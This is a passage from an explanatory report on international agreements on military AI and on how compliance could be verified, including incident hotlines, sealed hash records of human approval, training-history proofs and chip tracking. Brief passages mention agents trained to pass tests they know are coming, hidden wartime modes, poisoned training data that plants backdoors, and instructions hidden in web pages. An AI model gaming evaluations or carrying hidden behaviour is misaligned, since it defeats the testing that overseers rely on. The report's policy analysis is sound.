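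The A Coruña declaration lists 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The signatories include Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Reuters reported that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

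The most detailed promises about testing are in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. By late 2024, 58 countries, including the United States, had endorsed it. They agreed that states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life. They also agreed that states should monitor systems that keep learning or updating to make sure their critical safety features have not degraded, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

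The declaration explicitly covers decision support and the combining of intelligence data, so it would apply to the strait agent even if the agent controlled no weapons. It also covers updates, which the September CCW report left for later. But each government judges its own compliance, and neither China nor Russia has joined, so the declaration gives a navy facing either country little reassurance about that country's agents.

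The declaration's current status is unclear. The second Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from it. NSPM-11 still requires rigorous testing, which fits the declaration, but Hegseth's order to accept some misalignment for speed is harder to reconcile with it. A government can stop following a voluntary promise without formally cancelling it, and other governments may not be able to tell.

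### The United States, China and nuclear weapons

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first official talks devoted to AI. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a rare shared commitment on military AI between the two countries, and it concerns the most dangerous decision either could delegate.

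The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the early warning and planning that lead up to it. The Seoul blueprint is broader, calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. The Lima statement also provides no way to check compliance, and neither the United States nor China is likely to show the other its nuclear command software.

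### General agreements on AI

Governments have also made commitments about AI as a whole. In November 2026, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. They did not agree on deadlines or on how much risk is too much. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

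The companies' signatures could matter to armed forces, which build many of their agents on commercial models. If OpenAI learned of a dangerous fault and told the other signatories, a defence ministry that used the same model might hear of it sooner. But an outside test of a general model would reveal little about the agent a navy builds from it.

On 23 November, two days after the Review Conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight to support it, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Governments have not accepted this proposal, and they have been slow to respond to a similar appeal. In 2023 Guterres and the head of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They renewed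 the appeal in August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports.

Existing binding laws on AI mostly exclude military uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The European Union's AI Act likewise excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company might therefore have to meet legal requirements before selling an agent to a hospital, but none of them before selling a similar agent to an army.

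### What the commitments leave out

Most of the systems that armed forces and intelligence agencies are now adopting fall outside the CCW talks, because the December draft covers only weapons that can attack a target without human intervention. The draft does not cover the Maven Smart System, or the strait agent as long as a person orders each strike.

Rules that limit autonomous weapons but not decision support could encourage a state to add an approval button and give the officer a few seconds to press it. The system would then pass as decision support. The word "can" in the draft offers some protection, because a weapon able to attack by itself might count as autonomous even if its owner normally requires approval. But governments would have to agree on that reading, and a rival would have to find out what the software can do when the button is disabled.

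Intelligence analysis gets even less attention. The Political Declaration covers intelligence data that armed forces use, but it concerns military organisations, not civilian agencies such as the CIA. None of the commitments in the table requires an agency to tell readers that a model wrote a report. Governments are reluctant to discuss such rules with one another because doing so could reveal how their intelligence agencies work. Yet even without autonomous weapons, a mistranslated telephone call can send a patrol boat after the wrong ship.

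Existing rules only partly cover cyber agents. An agent that breaks into a network may not count as a weapon under the CCW draft, whose measures on perimeters and geographical scope suit physical weapons better. In 2015 UN experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states in cyberspace, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. These norms apply whether a person or an agent carries out an attack, but they do not require states to test an agent before releasing it or to limit how far it may spread on its own.

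## What could an agreement require, and could it be verified?

A state's promise about its military software reassures a rival only if the rival can tell whether the state is keeping it. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check one another's compliance. The more a state would gain by cheating, the better those checks must be. The table compares five possible agreements, from least to most demanding.

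| Agreement | What states promise | What a cheat gains | How others might notice | Who might accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and incident reports | To call when a machine misbehaves, and explain afterwards | A chance to blame a deliberate act on software | The other crew witnessed the incident | Most rivals, including the United States, Russia and China |
| Shared test methods | To exchange ways of testing agents | Other states' methods for nothing in return | It contributes little | American allies, perhaps also Washington and Beijing on narrow topics |
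| Testing before fielding | To complete agreed trials first | A lead of some months | Leaks, missing sea trials, failures in service | States that already endorse voluntary testing |
| Bans on particular delegations | That people decide on nuclear launches and on attacks on people | Faster reactions, and weapons that work without a radio link | Reaction times, wreckage, gaps in records | Most nuclear powers on launches, mainly supporters of a treaty on attacks |
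| Limits on the most capable models | To train no model above a set size without oversight | A better model than anyone else has | Satellite images, chip sales, whistleblowers | Probably neither the United States nor China at present |

### Rules for incidents

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped into each other at sea, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to practical talks held away from political attention. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It required crews to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and keep a safe distance when watching its ships.

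The agreement needed no inspectors, because the crew affected by a violation could see it. The two navies also met every year to discuss complaints, and the U.S. Navy reported such a meeting in Moscow as late as July 2018. When a Russian fighter rolled over an American reconnaissance plane in 2016, Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, counted it among the "rare hiccups" of a 44-year accord. This naval historian's judgement does not establish how many incidents the agreement prevented, but other governments thought the model worth copying. *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, from the European Leadership Network, lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, including the United States. The United States and China set up their own maritime safety consultations in 1998.

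*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement along the same lines. In the strait, it could require each navy to keep its drones two kilometres from the other's warships and to call within ten minutes of any approach that no officer had ordered. Radar can check the distance regardless of whether a person or a model is flying the drone. The call depends on honesty, because a navy could deliberately send a drone to test the other side's reaction and then blame its agent. The agreement could make that excuse less useful by holding each navy responsible for its drones no matter who gave the order.

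### Sharing tests, and promising to use them

Two navies could agree to test every agent against forged transponder signals and instructions hidden in web pages. Neither would share its best attacks, because doing so would reveal how it could defeat the other's agent, but both could use methods that are already public. But Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Britain's AI Security Institute says evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A developer could also train its agent to pass a test it knew was coming.

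A promise to complete the tests before deployment is harder to check. The other navy might see trials at sea, but it could not see trials in a simulator or tell which version of the agent was on board. Inviting observers would help, though they would see only the trials the host chose to run. Such partial evidence might be enough if each navy prefers to test provided the other does too, but not if a few months' lead could decide a war.

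### Banning particular delegations

Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, outlined a treaty on autonomous weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The treaty would require an accountable person to select every target and decide on every attack by a robotic weapon. It would exempt some human-supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, which leave no time for a human decision. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) also proposes a treaty that would require meaningful human control and ban weapons that operate without it.

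A ban on delegating nuclear launches to AI would be hard to verify, because evidence of cheating might appear only after a nuclear war had begun. The ban relies on self-interest, since leaders seldom want to give up that decision. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders, because automatic retaliation would still deter the attacker. A ban on delegating attacks on people would be easier to verify, since investigators could examine many attacks afterwards, but armed forces have much stronger reasons to break it.

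### Limiting the most capable models

Most proposals for limiting advanced AI set a threshold for the number of calculations used to train a model. More computing tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count chips more easily than measure capability. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above the threshold and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable.

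Researchers disagree widely about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, four of which include an outright ceiling. These ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so a ceiling that works today would have to fall over time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers limits on the research itself and lists 28 ways to check them.

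These ceilings would do little to stop a navy from building the strait agent, because the navy could use a model that the treaty allows. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

### Why inspectors cannot simply look at the software

Under a 1987 treaty, arms inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how they did this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Software gives off no comparable signal, and researchers are still trying to work out what a neural network does from its internal structure. Their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

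If the rival navy let an inspector board a drone boat in the strait, the inspector would find the same hull, cameras, radio and computer whether an officer or a model chose the targets. The navy would probably refuse a request to read the control software, because the code would show how to defeat the boat. Even if it agreed and the inspector found nothing, the navy could load a different version afterwards. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack by itself. The US National Security Commission on AI went further and called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research to change that.

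### Declarations and inspections

In traditional verification, a state declares its relevant sites and equipment, and inspectors visit to check the list and then look for anything missing from it. Finding what is missing is usually the hardest part. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, but in 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), once the agency knew where to look, its inspectors established that Iran had broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions.

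Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme, along with inspections, in 2015. The United States left that deal in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually reduced its compliance. Even good inspections could not keep either government in the agreement.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors revealed the programme. Other members had no formal way to detect the violation. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying the convention, partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI developers would raise the same objection. Military software also resembles biology in that civilian laboratories do much of the work and a peaceful project can look very like a military one.

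Insiders exposed the Soviet programme, so an AI agreement might protect and reward whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, along with staff interviews and ordinary espionage. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A handful of engineers could remove the approval step from a drone's software, so far fewer people might know about it than knew about the Soviet programme, which needed laboratories full of scientists.

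### Sealed records of human approval

Because inspectors cannot rule out autonomy beforehand, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Their method works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each recording into a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters even one bit of the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
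3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to all parties, stores the code with the time. The station's box also sends its code to a box on the drone, to show that the two were in contact. The order must come before the shot.
4. An international body collects the codes. The armed force keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, the body asks for the recordings of particular attacks, picked at random or because something looked suspicious. It calculates the codes again and checks that they match.

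Random checks can be efficient. Suppose an army cheats by letting software decide 5 per cent of its attacks, and recordings of the attacks would reveal this. A check of 60 random attacks would then have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If software decided only 1 per cent of attacks, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent.

Hash functions are in everyday use, and armed forces already record attacks by remotely controlled drones, but the glass boxes and the body that would collect the codes do not exist. Altmann wants engineers to develop and test the system, and to study systematically how a state might cheat it.

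One obvious way to cheat is to use a drone without a glass box. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) lists evidence that outsiders could collect without the owner's help. Signs of autonomy include a drone reacting faster than any person could, or a swarm of hundreds changing course together in response to events. Wreckage without a radio receiver would also strongly suggest autonomy, while the lack of a specialised AI chip would suggest that the drone was not autonomous. Intercepted orders could help too. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a swarm following a preprogrammed route can look autonomous from a distance.

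The sealed record also cannot prove that the operator exercised judgement, so it would not resolve Davidovic's objection to sign-offs based on data that an agent selected. It would at least show how long the operator had and what information was displayed. An investigator could then identify a problem, such as an officer approving forty targets at nine seconds each, without understanding the model.

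### Proof of how a model was trained

Hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, could help a state show how it trained a model without handing the model over. During training, the developer would save regular snapshots of the model, together with the data and code, and give inspectors a hash of each snapshot. The inspectors would later pick a stretch of the training at random and rerun it from one snapshot to the next on computers that both sides trust. If the result matched the next snapshot, the developer had described that stretch correctly. Power meters and devices on the network cables would help establish whether the data centre had also been doing undeclared work.

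Most of these methods are still being researched. Baker and colleagues note that the trusted computers would have to be built, and that a developer might design data to fool a partial rerun. They expect states to be able to evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until there is substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one obstacle by describing a way to record the traffic in and out of a computing cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. The method provides raw evidence of what the cluster did, but someone still has to judge whether the work complied with the rules.

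A verified training history also does not make a model safe. If an opponent had slipped 250 poisoned documents into the data to plant a backdoor, the rerun would reproduce it and the codes would still match. After approval, a navy could also retrain the model slightly on a few chips, probably too little computing for the inspectors to notice.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, arguing that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This is technically plausible but politically difficult, because governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

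### Finding large computing sites

Checks on declared data centres are of limited use if a state also has undeclared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of AI chips to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. But smuggled chips are harder to detect, because they don't emit radiation that border detectors can pick up, as nuclear material does.

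Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In the study behind that figure, a program that examined satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

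Existing chips would also be hard to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips counted worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think better research would trace all but about a million. The remaining million would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each, and they cannot rule out larger sites if a state works hard to hide them. New chips are easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need.

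Satellites and public records can already help locate large data centres, but no international body has the authority to register chips or inspect data centres to verify an agreement on AI agents. Even a perfect system for doing so would show that a rival was training a huge model, but not whether its navy had given an agent permission to launch drones.

### What the two navies could learn about each other

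The two navies in the strait could adapt the sealed records to their agents' drone launches. Each would store a code for every launch with a neutral country. After a dangerous encounter, a navy could release the recording of the officer's order, and the other could confirm that the recording existed at the time. The order and the sensor data would need separate codes so that the navy could release one without the other. A short record, such as the word "approved", would also need random characters added, because a rival could otherwise guess the word and check it against the code.

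Without seeing anything classified, the other navy could learn where the drone went, how quickly it responded and, if its owner cooperated, whether an officer had ordered the launch. With a code for the version that passed its trials, the navy might also learn whether the same version was running that day, but only if a trusted device on the drone's control system checked this. The navy could not learn the agent's goal, how the agent ranks ships, whether it has a hidden wartime mode, or whether the officer understood the order.

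A navy might learn more from its own radar than from the drone owner's paperwork. If drones always took off within four seconds of a ship changing course, even at three in the morning, the navy could reasonably conclude that no officer was deciding to launch them. The owner could hide this by programming a one-minute delay, but it would then lose the speed that made cheating worthwhile. That is a useful deterrent in peacetime, but in a war the owner could remove the delay at once, and the advantage might be decisive before the other navy noticed.

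### Do promises help if nobody can check them?

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States still regularly respect some rules that lack oversight. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

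A norm can also affect countries that reject it. After talks under the CCW stalled, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues still argue that the treaty made using them more damaging to a country's reputation. They do not measure that damage, and it was evidently not enough to stop either army from using them in a major war.

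Norms may work better against developing and testing autonomous weapons than against using them. An effective autonomous weapon needs years of development and many trials, which Gubrud and Altmann think would be difficult to conceal on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that inspections and intelligence would make cheating too risky for its uncertain benefits. A clear rule would also give engineers a reason to refuse if they were asked to break it, and something specific to report.

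The opposing view is that an unverifiable agreement would restrain only the governments that keep their promises. Altmann accepts much of this, so he wants sealed records to reassure governments that might otherwise cheat out of fear. Fujimoto and Benz likewise warn that arms control without credible verification may do little for security. An unverifiable agreement would also constrain open countries more than closed ones. A secret order to remove human approval might soon leak in a country with a free press and an assertive legislature, while a closed government could hide it for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

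The bans on dumdum bullets and undetectable fragments are weak evidence against this view because, like the ban on blinding lasers, they required armies to give up little. But an honest state does not always lose much when a rival cheats. If the other navy ignores the hotline, the first has lost only the expense of setting it up. If the other navy skips its trials, the first may be a few months behind. If the other navy secretly lets its boats fire without approval, the first could lose ships before its officers have read the alert.
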